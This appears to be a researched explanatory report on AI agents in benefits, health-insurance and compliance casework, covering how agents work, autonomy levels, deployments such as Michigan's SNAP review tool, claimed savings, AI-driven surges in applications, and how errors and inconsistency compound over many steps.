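# AI agents in administrative and compliance work: uses, reliability and oversight

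## What an agent does when it handles a case

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using software tools. In administrative and compliance work, the goal is usually to move a case forward. The case may be an application for a benefit, a bank's check on a new customer, or a clinic's request for prior authorization, the approval a US health insurer must give before it pays for a treatment. The agent can open the file, look up records in other systems, fill in forms and send letters. It can also enter the decision if the institution permits it. A chatbot only answers questions, so it can explain how to apply for a benefit but cannot process the application.

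Usage of the terms varies. In its article *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the OECD uses "agentic AI" only for several agents that divide a long task among themselves. A benefits application needs only one agent, though an agency may split the work among several.

### What the work consists of

Administrative procedures have different rules but share most of their steps. Staff take in an application, check that it is complete and gather evidence. They apply a rule to the evidence, record the result, make a decision and notify the applicant, who may then appeal. Compliance work in a private firm follows much the same steps. A bank collects a customer's identity documents, compares them with official lists, records why it accepted or refused the customer, and deals with any complaint.

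*AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much of this work UK central government does. It lists 377 services and identifies 201 that require an official to make a decision, which usually changes a government record. These services handle about 143 million transactions a year. Each involves about seven tasks on average, most commonly recording and filing information and checking that the applicant's information is accurate.

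The researchers rated 84% of these transactions as highly automatable because at least three quarters of the tasks behind them are routine. They relied on the services' web pages, without help from the agencies, so the figure is an estimate of what might be possible, not a measurement of any system at work. Benefits were among the least automatable topics, and appeals against visa or immigration decisions were among the least automatable services.

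### The agent loop

Inside an agent, a language model and some ordinary software take turns. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent, and the outline is the same for casework:

1. The software assembles a prompt that contains the goal, the instructions, a list of available tools and what is known about the case so far.
2. The model produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, which is one action in another system, such as reading a record or sending a payment.
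3. If the model requested a tool call, the software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt.
4. The model receives the longer prompt and produces its next request. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. That message may report finished work or ask the user a question.

If an agent requests an applicant's wage record and it lists two employers while the form lists one, the agent's next tool call may be a letter asking about the second job. No programmer had to write a branch for that situation in advance. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) says that a person sets "the goal and the boundaries rather than directing each step".

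An agent's output includes its closing message and, as Bolin points out, the changes its tool calls make outside the conversation. In casework, those changes matter most. A message saying that a letter has gone out does not prove that it was sent. An agent may also make hundreds of tool calls on one task, which can produce more text than the model can take in at once. When the text grows too long, OpenAI's coding agent replaces the earlier material with a shorter version. An agent that worked the same way on a thick case file would rely on a condensed version of documents it read earlier.

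*Building effective agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, advises developers on keeping the loop under control. At each step, the agent should check its progress against real results, such as a tool's response. It can pause for a person at set checkpoints or when something blocks it, and developers often add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

### How agents differ from fixed scripts

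Offices automated procedures long before language models existed. Rule-based automation, which vendors sell as robotic process automation, is software that follows steps that programmers set in advance. A script might copy a number from a certain box on one screen to a certain box on another, quickly and in the same way every time. If a website redesign moves the box, the script fails or copies the wrong thing. It also has no step for handling a handwritten letter in which an applicant states her income.

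An agent can handle the letter. It can also try another approach when a page looks different or a document is in the wrong place. This flexibility also means that it may handle the same case differently a second time.

*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compares a script and an agent on a real clerical task. A breast specialist in Brazil had been fetching patients' scan reports from a laboratory's website by hand. The task has nine steps, including logging in, finding the patient, choosing the right scans, downloading the reports and updating a spreadsheet. Both systems ran the task for the same 69 patients, and again a week later.

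| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices about which reports to download | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Reports missed, out of 142 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong or duplicate reports downloaded | 5 | 11 |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.03 | $0.19 |

The agent's five missed reports were all in the first round. A week later, with the same patients and criteria, it missed none. The share of eligible reports it found rose by seven percentage points between rounds, while none of the script's scores changed by more than 1.5. The researchers had already chosen a setting that makes the model's output less variable.

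The script's errors were also easier to trace than the agent's. Schulz and colleagues found from the script's logs that it made wrong downloads because it sometimes picked the wrong part of the web page. They corrected the code and saw no more errors of that kind. They did not explain why the agent changed from one week to the next.

This test revealed little about the value of an agent's flexibility, because the website kept the same layout throughout. The agent also ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small model that is now well behind the best. The result supports only the narrower conclusion that a script is the better tool for a fixed task on a stable system. Anthropic similarly recommends the simplest design that works, with the path fixed in code for well-defined tasks and an agent only where nobody can predict the steps.

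In practice, systems usually combine agents with fixed procedures. The agent in the Brazilian experiment relied on ordinary code to filter the scans, save the files and catch duplicates. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes how established automation platforms now also let users use an agent for one step of an otherwise fixed procedure, such as drafting a reply or routing a message.

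### One application in twelve steps

An invented case shows where an agent would fit. Dana Reyes applies for SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. Her 20-year-old son lives with her, has a job and buys his own food. A lodger rents the spare room and eats separately. She lists herself on the form as a household of one.

The steps follow *Certification of Eligible Households* in the eCFR, the continuously updated online version of US federal regulations. A step affects rights if it determines what the household receives, when that starts, or how the household can object.

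| Step | What happens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the form | It arrives online at 9 pm on a Sunday with a name, an address and a signature, which is enough to file. | Only reads |
| 2. Record the filing date | The office is closed, so the agent enters Monday. | Affects rights |
| 3. Check for urgent need | The agent finds none and puts the case on the normal track. | Affects rights |
| 4. Check completeness | The son's wages are missing. | Only reads |
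| 5. Ask for proof | The agent writes to Reyes, who gets at least ten days to reply, and to the son's employer. | Changes a record |
| 6. Gather evidence | The employer never answers. The wage database has nothing recent, and the only payslip is three months old. | Only reads |
| 7. Book the interview | The agent finds a time and lists the unclear points for the eligibility worker, who holds the interview. | Changes a record |
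| 8. Settle who is in the household | The agent adds the son and leaves out the lodger. | Changes a record |
| 9. Settle the income | The agent enters an estimate based on the old payslip. | Changes a record |
| 10. Decide | The two incomes together exceed the limit, so the application fails. | Affects rights |
| 11. Notify | Reyes receives a letter of denial. | Affects rights |
| 12. Handle the appeal | Reyes sends a new payslip that shows shorter hours and asks for a hearing. The agent registers the request and assembles the file. | Affects rights |

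Some of the steps that affect rights come early and look like clerical work. Benefits run from the filing date, so a wrong date at step 2 can cost an eligible household money. Step 3 determines how long the household waits. The normal SNAP limit is 30 days from filing, or 7 days for urgent cases, according to USDA's *Regulatory Basis for Interviews*. The letter at step 11 also affects rights, because an applicant who does not know the reason for a denial can hardly contest it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2006) required a written denial to explain its basis and mention the right to a fair hearing.

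A mistake in a step that only involves reading can still cause harm, because later steps rely on what the agent read. If the agent misreads the payslip at step 6, the wrong figure passes into step 9 and then into the decision.

A script could handle steps 2 and 7, but steps 8 and 9 are harder. Under the SNAP rules, a person under 22 who lives with a parent belongs to the parent's household even if he buys his own food, while a lodger who gets no meals may count separately. Reyes's form doesn't show whether either case applies, so the agent has to find out who lives at the address before it can apply the rule. If every attempt to verify the wages fails, the rules allow a figure based on "the best available information", and the eligibility worker has to make that judgement. A three-month-old payslip may be the best information available but may also be wrong, as Reyes argues at step 12.

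An agent can also misread an applicant's silence, because a refusal to cooperate and a missed interview can both reach it as no reply. The agency may deny an application if the household refuses to cooperate, but it must not treat a missed interview as a refusal. If there is any doubt, it must offer help instead.

eCFR lets a state use its own policy for living arrangements that the federal text does not clearly cover, provided that it applies the policy "fairly, equitably and consistently". That condition is hard for an agent to meet, because it may treat the same file differently a week later. A script would more easily be consistent, but only for arrangements that its programmers had thought of.

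### Four levels of autonomy

The office decides how much of the Reyes case an agent handles alone. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, written for federal departments, describes four levels of autonomy, using scheduling a meeting as the example.

| Level | Scheduling a meeting | The Reyes application |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Software suggests times, and a person chooses one and sends the invitations. | The agent points out the missing wages and the rule about sons under 22. A worker writes every letter and makes every entry. |
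| 2. Semi-autonomous | The system proposes a time and drafts an invitation for approval. | The agent drafts the request for proof, the income estimate and the denial. Nothing takes effect until a worker approves it. |
| 3. High autonomy | The system schedules the meeting on a general instruction, logs what it did and notifies the user. | A worker tells the agent to process the application. It works through the steps within its permissions and reports back, while the worker still holds the interview. |
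| 4. Adaptive autonomy | The system watches for changes, reschedules within limits and passes exceptions to a person. | The agent keeps watching the file. If the employer replies on day 20 it recalculates the income, and if two wage records conflict it calls in a worker. |

The change from level 2 to level 3 matters most. A mistaken estimate of the son's wages is still a draft on a worker's screen at level 2, but at level 3 it may already be in the record when the worker learns of it. An office can also use different levels within one case, for example by letting the agent check completeness on its own at step 4 but only draft at step 10.

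The Government of Canada leans towards that kind of mixture. Its guide recommends that agents start with permission only to read and draft, and get permission to edit or send only for the step that needs it. It also recommends that a person confirm any action that changes a record, unless the effect is demonstrably small and easy to reverse. Rebooking Reyes's interview might qualify for this exception, but denying her application would not, and the guide favours leaving final decisions to public servants. Whatever the level, a designated person remains accountable for what the agent does.

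Organisations that already use agents describe similar limits. OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 companies and public bodies, none of which reported giving an agent unlimited autonomy. The organisations usually required human approval for irreversible actions, such as payments. These are their own accounts, and most of those approached did not take part.

The World Economic Forum (2026) goes much further, imagining a housing-benefit claim that arrives at nine on a Sunday evening. By Monday morning, three agencies have assessed the claim and it has been approved, with no government employee involved. Reyes applied at the same hour, but her case could not end that way because current SNAP rules require an eligibility worker to interview her, and the law sets other limits on who may decide. Where the law leaves the choice to an office, the office must still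 decide which of the twelve steps it can hand over, what evidence would justify doing so, and who would be responsible.

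## Where agents are being used and what they have saved

Benefits offices have mostly used AI for single steps of a case like Reyes's. Their tools point out possible mistakes or answer a worker's questions, and the worker still decides. Many of these tools are not agents, because they cannot change records.

They can be seen most closely in SNAP. The federal government measures how much money states pay out wrongly, and from October 2027 it will start charging many states for these errors.

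### How often states pay the wrong amount

States run SNAP, but the federal government has always paid for the benefits. Every month, state auditors take a random sample of households, recheck their files and interview them again. These reviews produce each state's payment error rate, which is the sum of overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits issued. USDA (2026) put the national rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion.

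The rate is a useful baseline for how people do this work now, but it has limits. It counts dollars, so it does not mean that one case in ten is wrong. As Chohlas-Wood explains in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), it excludes small differences (up to $56 in 2024) and includes errors caused by an applicant never reporting a job. It does not measure delay. It also leaves out eligible people whom the state wrongly turned away, as a finance expert tells Blake in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Auditors measure those mistakes separately, so if Reyes's denial was a mistake, it would not count toward her state's main rate.

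The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the federal budget law of 2025, makes this rate expensive. Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) gives the scale of charges:

| State's payment error rate | Share of benefit costs the state must pay |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | None |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

Thirty-five states may have to pay, based on the 2025 figures. The law temporarily exempts states with the highest error rates, so a state that was above 13.32% in 2025 pays nothing until fiscal year 2029, while a state at 13% faces the highest charge a year earlier. The law also cuts the federal share of states' administrative costs from 50% to 25%, which leaves states with less money for the staff who could prevent errors.

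Michigan's SNAP payment error rate rose from 9.53% in 2024 to 9.89% in 2025, just short of the top band. McClallen (2026), in *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*, reports that the state faces a possible charge of $300 million and is spending $37.5 million to bring the rate down. The 2025 figures cannot show whether such efforts work. They cover October 2024 to September 2025, and states began their coordinated efforts only after the law passed in July 2025, according to the National Governors Association's *NGA Statement on SNAP Payment Error Rates Data*.

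### Michigan's case reader

Michigan's health department uses a tool called MiCARA, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant, to check SNAP cases before issuing benefits. It combines fixed rules with AI that flags possible errors or inconsistencies in a case. The AI runs on Google's Vertex AI platform, according to Daily Press' *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*. The department says eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision.

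In March 2026 David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators that the tool had made 17,500 of these checks possible in three months and caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors. Accounts differ on how many cases that sum came from. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) links it to about 1,500 case reads, or about $100 per case, while Blake links it to all 17,500, which would be less than $9 per case.

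Both versions refer to potential errors. Officials have not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case that was correct, and the total does not show how many errors staff confirmed. The sum is also small compared with Michigan's wrong payments. A $300 million charge at the 10% rate implies about $3 billion a year in benefits, and so roughly $300 million a year in wrong payments. Michigan would have to find far more than it reported in March to change its error rate noticeably.

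The civil liberties group ACLU of Michigan has asked the state for its records on the tool to find out whether the AI makes more mistakes when an application is complicated or the applicant's first language is not English. One reason for the concern is that Michigan's earlier unemployment fraud system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people.

Other states have bought tools with a similar purpose. Nevada spent about $1 million on software from the analytics company SAS that scores possible errors by risk, so workers can start with the most likely ones. SAS says the software helped staff find $130,000 a month in overpayments in its first two months. At that rate, the overpayments found would equal the purchase price in about eight months, not counting staff time. Nevada says the system has caused no wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same product,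 and Florida's lawmakers have approved $4 million for machine learning, as Blake reports. New York City uses AI to find mismatched calculations before a worker processes a case, according to ArcaMax.

### Would flagging errors save money?

Software can help a state with few reviewers in two ways. A statistical model can rank cases by risk, but the reviewer still has to search each file for a mistake that may not be there. A language model can read every file and point to a particular problem, such as a wage entry that does not match the payslip.

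Chohlas-Wood compared these approaches in a simulation built on federal audit records from 2022 to 2024. Review guided by risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as review that combined the scores with AI flags. Most of the difference comes from what the simulation assumes about a reviewer's time and success:

| | Working from risk scores | Working from AI flags |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer checks | One part of a case, such as earned income | One possible error |
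| Time per check | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance that a check corrects an error that is there | 50% | 80% |

The simulation also assumes that four in five flags are real errors. On these figures, a reviewer with flags can check 12 in an hour and correct seven or eight errors. A reviewer with risk scores can check six parts of cases in the same hour and would correct about three, even if all six contained errors.

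The advantage held when Chohlas-Wood tried a wide range of other assumptions. Nobody has yet established the real figures, but a state could measure several of them from its own reviews, including the rate of false flags, which Michigan has not disclosed.

AI also cannot flag an error that leaves no trace in the file, and better models would not change that. If Reyes had never mentioned her son and no document named him, there would be nothing to flag. The simulation therefore assumes that AI cannot detect errors of this kind, such as income from a job the applicant never disclosed. A risk model might still rank her case as high-risk, because it works from patterns in past cases, but a reviewer would have to ask her to find out about the son.

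### Tools that answer questions and fill in forms

Much of a caseworker's difficulty is in working out what the rules require, before any payment error occurs. In May 2026, Code for America (2026), a non-profit that builds technology for public services, announced a partnership with Anthropic to develop the SNAP Policy Navigator. When a worker asks, for example, how a change in a client's income affects benefits, the tool searches federal, state and county policy and answers in plain language, with its sources and suggested next steps. Jana Rhyu of Code for America told GovExec that the worker gets "clarity on policy, not a decision on overall eligibility" (*Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support*, 2026).

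The partners also plan tools to review eligibility documents and draft letters to recipients, but their announcement gave no results. Access to current policy is important for this work, since the best general model answered only 71.7% of SNAP questions correctly in Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026).

A form-filling assistant being piloted in California comes closer to an agent. Nava, a company that builds public benefits software, developed it with the non-profit Amplifi, and about a dozen staff at the Riverside County Children and Families Commission are using it. While a worker talks to a resident, the assistant scans the application form and lists what is missing. It then searches the organisation's databases, fills in the form, marks each field it completed and shows where the data came from. The worker corrects the entries and approves the application, which puts the assistant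 at level 2 on Canada's scale of autonomy.

Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* reports that, in feedback to the developers, staff said they had more time to talk with clients. They also asked for changes, such as hiding the assistant's running commentary, which distracted them. The article gives no measurement of time saved or errors avoided.

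Nava has tested another of its tools more rigorously. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a randomised trial in which 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical client questions drawn from real experience. Seeing the chatbot's responses improved their accuracy by an estimated 40% on average, and by more on the harder questions. This is much better evidence than a user satisfaction survey, although some of the researchers work for Nava. The trial tested only the chatbot's advice. The chatbot took no action on a case, and the trial did not follow any real application to see whether the family received the right amount.

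The same team then ran a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers in Los Angeles County, comparing those who had the chatbot with a group who did not. About 65% of those with access used it, and they submitted an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use fell over time. The researchers could not establish whether the chatbot made the job less burdensome, because the sample was small and too few people answered the final survey. *Due Process on Hold*, a 2026 paper on queues in SNAP, notes that chatbots help caseworkers with factual questions when the chatbots are accurate.

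### Health insurance, banking and procurement

US health care spends more than $1 trillion a year on administration, but that is the total cost of the work, not the amount agents have saved. An institution saves money only if agents cut its spending by more than the cost of the software, the people who check it and the correction of its mistakes.

The work that agents can take on in these fields resembles benefits casework:

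| Work | What an agent can do | Who decides | Acts or advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | Find the relevant notes in a patient's record, fill in the insurer's form, submit it and check on its progress | The insurer | Acts for the clinic, within limits the clinic sets |
| Customer checks | Read identity documents, compare names with official lists and ask for missing papers | A compliance officer in doubtful cases | Gathers evidence and advises |
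| Money-laundering alerts | Collect the account history behind a suspicious payment and draft an explanation | An analyst, who closes the alert or reports it | Mostly advises |
| Procurement | Draft tender documents, compare bids with the requirements and match invoices to contracts | The official who awards the contract or approves payment | Mostly advises |

In prior authorization, both the clinic and the insurer can use agents. If the clinic's agent writes fuller requests and the insurer's agent responds with more questions, each side may handle its messages faster while the patient waits just as long. Counting the hours saved at the clinic would miss this. A better test would compare, with and without agents, how long similar patients wait for a decision and how often the insurer later reverses a denial.

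Banks can easily count how many alerts an analyst closes in a day, but it is much harder for them to know how many should have stayed open, because they may never learn that a customer was laundering money. An agent that helps analysts close alerts twice as fast saves money only if it doesn't also cause them to miss more crimes. In procurement, a mistaken payment is more serious than a mistaken draft because the money may be hard to recover.

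### Internal government services

Government staff use AI most visibly as a chatbot for writing and research. The US State Department's chatbot, StateChat, has more than 62,000 users. The Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* reports that it saves users an average of two hours a week. The fund invested $18.2 million in the department's AI programme, so it has an interest in showing good results.

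The only figures for this saving are users' own estimates. The State Department ran a voluntary staff survey in August and September 2025. *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout* (Smith, 2026) reports 2,706 usable responses and an average saving of 1.6 hours a week for each task. The department said that statistical inference from the survey was not appropriate. People who like a tool are more likely to answer questions about it, and respondents have to guess how long the work would have taken without it. Some regular users reported no saving, partly because they spent time checking the chatbot's output.

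The larger totals are also hard to reconcile. Two hours a week for 62,000 people would be 124,000 hours a week. The fund reports saving 20,000 hours a week across the most common uses, or about one million a year, but projects that it will save nearly two million hours in 2026. It values those hours at $94 million, although an hour freed from drafting saves a department money only if the department then needs fewer staff or does more useful work.

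Other agencies' figures vary just as widely. CDC, the US public health agency, estimates that its chatbot has saved 41,460 staff hours and $3.7 million in labour costs. More than 10,000 staff have used it, so that is about four hours per person in total. OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, reports that Pennsylvania state employees in a pilot of the product saved an average of 95 minutes a day, close to a full working day every week. OpenAI also describes a translation office in Minnesota that estimates it saves the state $120,000 to $140,000 a month. That estimate is more reliable than estimates of staff hours because it refers to money the state no longer spends on outside translators.

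Services for the public are moving more slowly towards agents. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports that New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim, and that some states are introducing chatbots to answer questions about Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Estonia's Bürokratt connects AI assistants in more than 18 government organisations, so citizens can say what they need and learn which services and steps are involved. The Inter-American Development Bank's *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026) calls this an early glimpse of agents in government. The bank also describes an agent that carries out a procedure, but this example is still hypothetical. The agent would renew a business licence and pass difficult cases to a person.

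### Why governments might still want agents

The evidence of savings is thin, but institutions' current processes are also costly and often unfair. Michigan denied 259,311 SNAP applications in 2025 (McClallen, *State denied nearly 260,000 SNAP applications in Michigan last year*, 2026). In 82,547 of those cases, one reason was that the applicant had not attended an intake interview within 30 days. Some of these applicants were probably ineligible anyway, but others may have missed a call at work or failed to find a free appointment. An agent could help them by offering evening appointments, sending reminders and rebooking missed calls, without deciding whether they were eligible.

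People also apply the same programme unevenly. Nine states had payment error rates below 6% in 2025, while six states and Washington, D.C. were above 13.32%. Differences in state policy and in the households served may explain part of that gap, but an applicant's chance of receiving the right amount still seems to depend on where she lives. A tool that checked every file against the same rules could narrow the gap if it applied them consistently.

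Some people never apply for benefits they qualify for. Chen and colleagues estimate that more than $228 billion in US benefits goes unclaimed each year. Caseworkers can help people claim, but they have to learn complicated rules for many programmes, and agencies struggle to keep experienced staff. One former caseworker compared the job to an email inbox that is always full. If an agent took over the forms, the same number of workers could help more families.

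States already depend on large computer systems to determine eligibility, and those systems make mistakes, so agents would not always be replacing careful human judgement. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026), in *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, report the case of Marie Noon, a Michigan woman who was eligible for Medicaid but lost out on coverage in 2025 because of an error in the state's benefits system. She had to contest the error for months. An agent that noticed the contradiction in her file and alerted a worker could have spared her much of that time.

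All of this depends on what the institution wants from the agent. A state can lower its payment error rate by paying people correctly, or by demanding so much proof that eligible people give up, since the main rate would not count them. *167K Michiganders fell off SNAP since last summer* (Rahman, 2026) links the drop in enrolment to new work requirements and paperwork, not to AI, but it shows how many people can leave a programme when its demands increase. Amanda Renteria, the head of Code for America, recommends trying AI tools in small counties first and watching for sharp drops in eligibility. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* argues more broadly that an accurate programme has not succeeded if it fails to reach people who need it.

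### When applicants use agents too

An office that processes applications faster may also receive more of them, because applicants have access to the same technology. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses the term "agentic flooding" for cases where AI causes a surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a service. The term includes surges from people using ordinary chatbots that can search the web, even if they submit every form by hand.

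The researchers used language models to search for possible cases in 12 countries, and a person reviewed the results. They included a case only if there was a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a public statement by an official or a reputable source that AI was involved. Of the 2,288 services they considered, 84 met all three conditions, across 11 jurisdictions. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of these services.

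The caseload of certain German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, rose by 55% in 2025, and the courts largely attributed the rise to AI-generated claims. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people have used AI-generated medical certificates to try to obtain disability benefits. But most of the cases the researchers studied involved ordinary people acting in good faith, and 87% arose because AI made it easy to write legally sophisticated text. The researchers have not yet seen clear evidence of agents navigating government websites by themselves on a large scale.

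The study cannot show how much of the extra demand AI caused. Only 25 of the cases have figures for demand over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Officials may also notice AI use more readily in a long, polished letter than in a form with short boxes, in which case some of AI's effect would go unnoticed.

Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest near-term risk in services where a successful request is worth money and difficult paperwork used to deter people. Tax returns, court claims and Dutch homeowners' objections to property valuations fit that description. A columnist in Computer Weekly estimated that an agent could appeal against a UK council tax band for about 12p. At that price, even a small chance of winning makes an appeal worthwhile. Services are less exposed if they require an in-person visit or accept only one request per person each year.

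Charging a fee is the quickest response for any service that can already take payments. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests after a wave of AI-generated submissions. A £20 fee on an appeal that costs 12p to produce would deter many people, but it would deter a poor person with a good case sooner than a wealthy person with a weak one. Charging people to apply for welfare is also illegal in many places. A fee per request doesn't limit the length of a submission, so the court would still have to read all 4,000 pages.

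Governments can also increase their capacity to handle requests. In 21 of the 84 cases, they introduced AI tools in response, nearly always for one step, such as analysing public comments or detecting false certificates. Forms with fixed fields would make requests easier to process, and digital identity checks would let an office limit how many each person submits, but such changes can take years.

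Some of the new demand will come from people claiming what the law already entitles them to. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past, so a rise in successful claims would cost money however efficiently officials handled them. A government that wants eligible people to receive the money can sometimes remove the application altogether. TNO's *When AI floods government services* suggests paying some benefits automatically, which would leave no application for either side's agent to handle.

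## How errors build up over many steps

Most tools that offices now use handle one step of a case, and a worker reviews the result before the case moves on. An agent that takes a case from intake to decision has no such review unless the office adds one. Even if the agent rarely makes a mistake at any single step, it may get a large share of cases wrong.

### The chance of getting every step right

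The simplest model assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability, p, and that what happens at one step has no effect on the others. The chance that all n steps succeed is then p multiplied by itself n times, or p^n. Dana Reyes's SNAP application had twelve steps, which gives these results:

| Success rate at each step | Cases with all twelve steps right | Faulty cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
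| 95% | 54% | 460 |
| 99% | 89% | 114 |
| 99.5% | 94% | 58 |
| 99.92% | 99% | 10 |

If a case takes 12 steps, an agent that gets 99% of steps right still makes a mistake in about one case in nine. To get 99% of cases right, it can make a mistake at only about one step in 1,200.

These figures depend on what counts as a step. Gathering evidence was one step in the Reyes case, but it might take ten tool calls. If every step took ten calls and each call could fail independently, the agent would need to get 99.99% of calls right to still get 99% of cases right. Offices can avoid the problem by testing whole cases instead of multiplying scores for single steps.

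### What checks can repair

The formula also assumes that errors are never corrected. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 5% of steps, and a check after each step catches and repairs four in five of these mistakes. Only 1% of steps then remain wrong, and the share of error-free cases rises from 54% to 89%, the same as for an unchecked agent that makes a fifth as many mistakes.

If the check also wrongly changes one correct step in a hundred, the share of cases that come out right falls to 79%. If the office checks only six of the twelve steps and the checks introduce no errors, the share is 69%. A single check at the end that repairs four in five faulty cases would get 91% of cases right, but by then the agent may already have sent Reyes a letter of denial. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, recommend checks at critical points to keep bad output from reaching high-stakes or irreversible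 decisions, but they do not measure how many errors such checks catch.

Agents fix some problems themselves, especially when a tool reports an error. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and most models still completed nearly as many tasks as before. When a tool times out, the agent receives an error message and can try again. But when an agent misreads a payslip, it gets a plausible figure and no error message, so it has no reason to check the document again.

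### Hard cases and early mistakes

Errors also tend to cluster in hard cases, which can make p^n too pessimistic. Suppose four cases in five are simple, and the agent gets 99.5% of their steps right. The rest involve complicated households and missing documents, and the agent gets 77% of their steps right. The average is still 95% per step, so the formula predicts that 54% of cases will be right. But the agent gets 94% of the simple cases and 4% of the hard ones right, or 76% overall.

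The total is better, but the result is very bad for people with complicated cases. A pilot that used only simple cases would show 94% and not reveal the problem.

The formula can overestimate an agent's reliability when early mistakes carry into later steps. Testers who examine one step at a time usually give the agent correct information to start from. In a real case, the agent works with whatever the earlier steps produced, such as a wage misread from Reyes's payslip. Comparing the income estimate with the recorded wage won't reveal the error, because both come from the same misreading, so a reviewer will see it only by going back to the payslip.

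### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A single success rate does not show whether an agent would do the same thing if it handled a case again. Researchers therefore run each task several times and report three measures:

- **Pass@1** is the share of tasks an agent completes correctly on a single attempt, usually averaged over several attempts.
- **Pass@k** is the share it completes correctly at least once in k attempts.
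- **Pass^k** is the share it completes correctly on every one of k attempts.

Suppose testers run a task m times and the agent succeeds c times. They can estimate the measures for that task as follows, and then average over all tasks:

- pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. For example, an agent might succeed in four runs out of five. There are ten ways to choose three of the five runs. Four of those choices contain only successes, so pass^3 is 40%. All ten contain at least one success, so pass@3 is 100%. Cubing the 80% success rate would give 51% for pass^3. That method tends to overestimate consistency when there are few runs.

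Two imaginary agents with the same average show why the difference matters:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| How it performs | Always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest | Has a 60% chance on every task |
| Pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| Pass@3 | 60% | 93.6% |
| Pass^3 | 60% | 21.6% |

An office could use agent A if it learned which kinds of cases the agent fails on and gave those to staff. It could not do this with agent B, which may fail on any case, so two families with identical circumstances could get different decisions.

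Agent B's high pass@3 would help only if someone could tell which of its three answers was right. Repeated runs would expose many of B's mistakes because its answers would often disagree, but they would not expose A's, because when A gets a case wrong, it does so on every run. An office can repeat a run safely only if the agent is drafting, since three live runs might send an applicant three letters.

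### What makes an agent inconsistent

Real agents fall between A and B. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports on agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a clerk would. One agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, attempted the same set of tasks ten times. It solved about 78% of them at least once but only 36% every time, so its results on about 42% of the tasks varied from run to run.

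The researchers also ran several models three times each. The last column shows what pass^3 would be if every task were equally hard for the agent, as for agent B:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass^3 | Pass^3 if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 61% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 45% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 51% | 36% | 13% |

The agents were much more consistent than agent B because their failures clustered in certain tasks. But even Claude failed at least once on nearly 40% of tasks.

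One possible cause of inconsistency is the randomness that developers build into a model's output. Removing it made two smaller models more consistent but a third less so. Purely cosmetic changes to the screen also had an effect, lowering Claude's pass^3 from 61% to 56%.

Clearer instructions helped all three models in the table. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what would count as success, pass^3 rose from 45% to 58% for GPT-5, from 61% to 67% for Claude, and by less for Kimi. An office could do the same by, for example, stating an age limit for proof of income. If it asks only for "recent" proof, an agent may accept a three-month-old payslip in one run and reject it in another.

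The agents improved further when a simulated user told them what they had done wrong and let them retry up to five times. Kimi's pass^3 reached 63%. That result is too optimistic for casework, because the simulated user had access to the test's marking, while a caseworker usually wouldn't know the right answer in advance.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also gave each agent a plan based on its earlier runs. After two rounds, this raised GPT-5's pass^3, a measure of consistency, from 58% to 65% but slightly lowered Claude's.

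### Do longer tasks go wrong faster?

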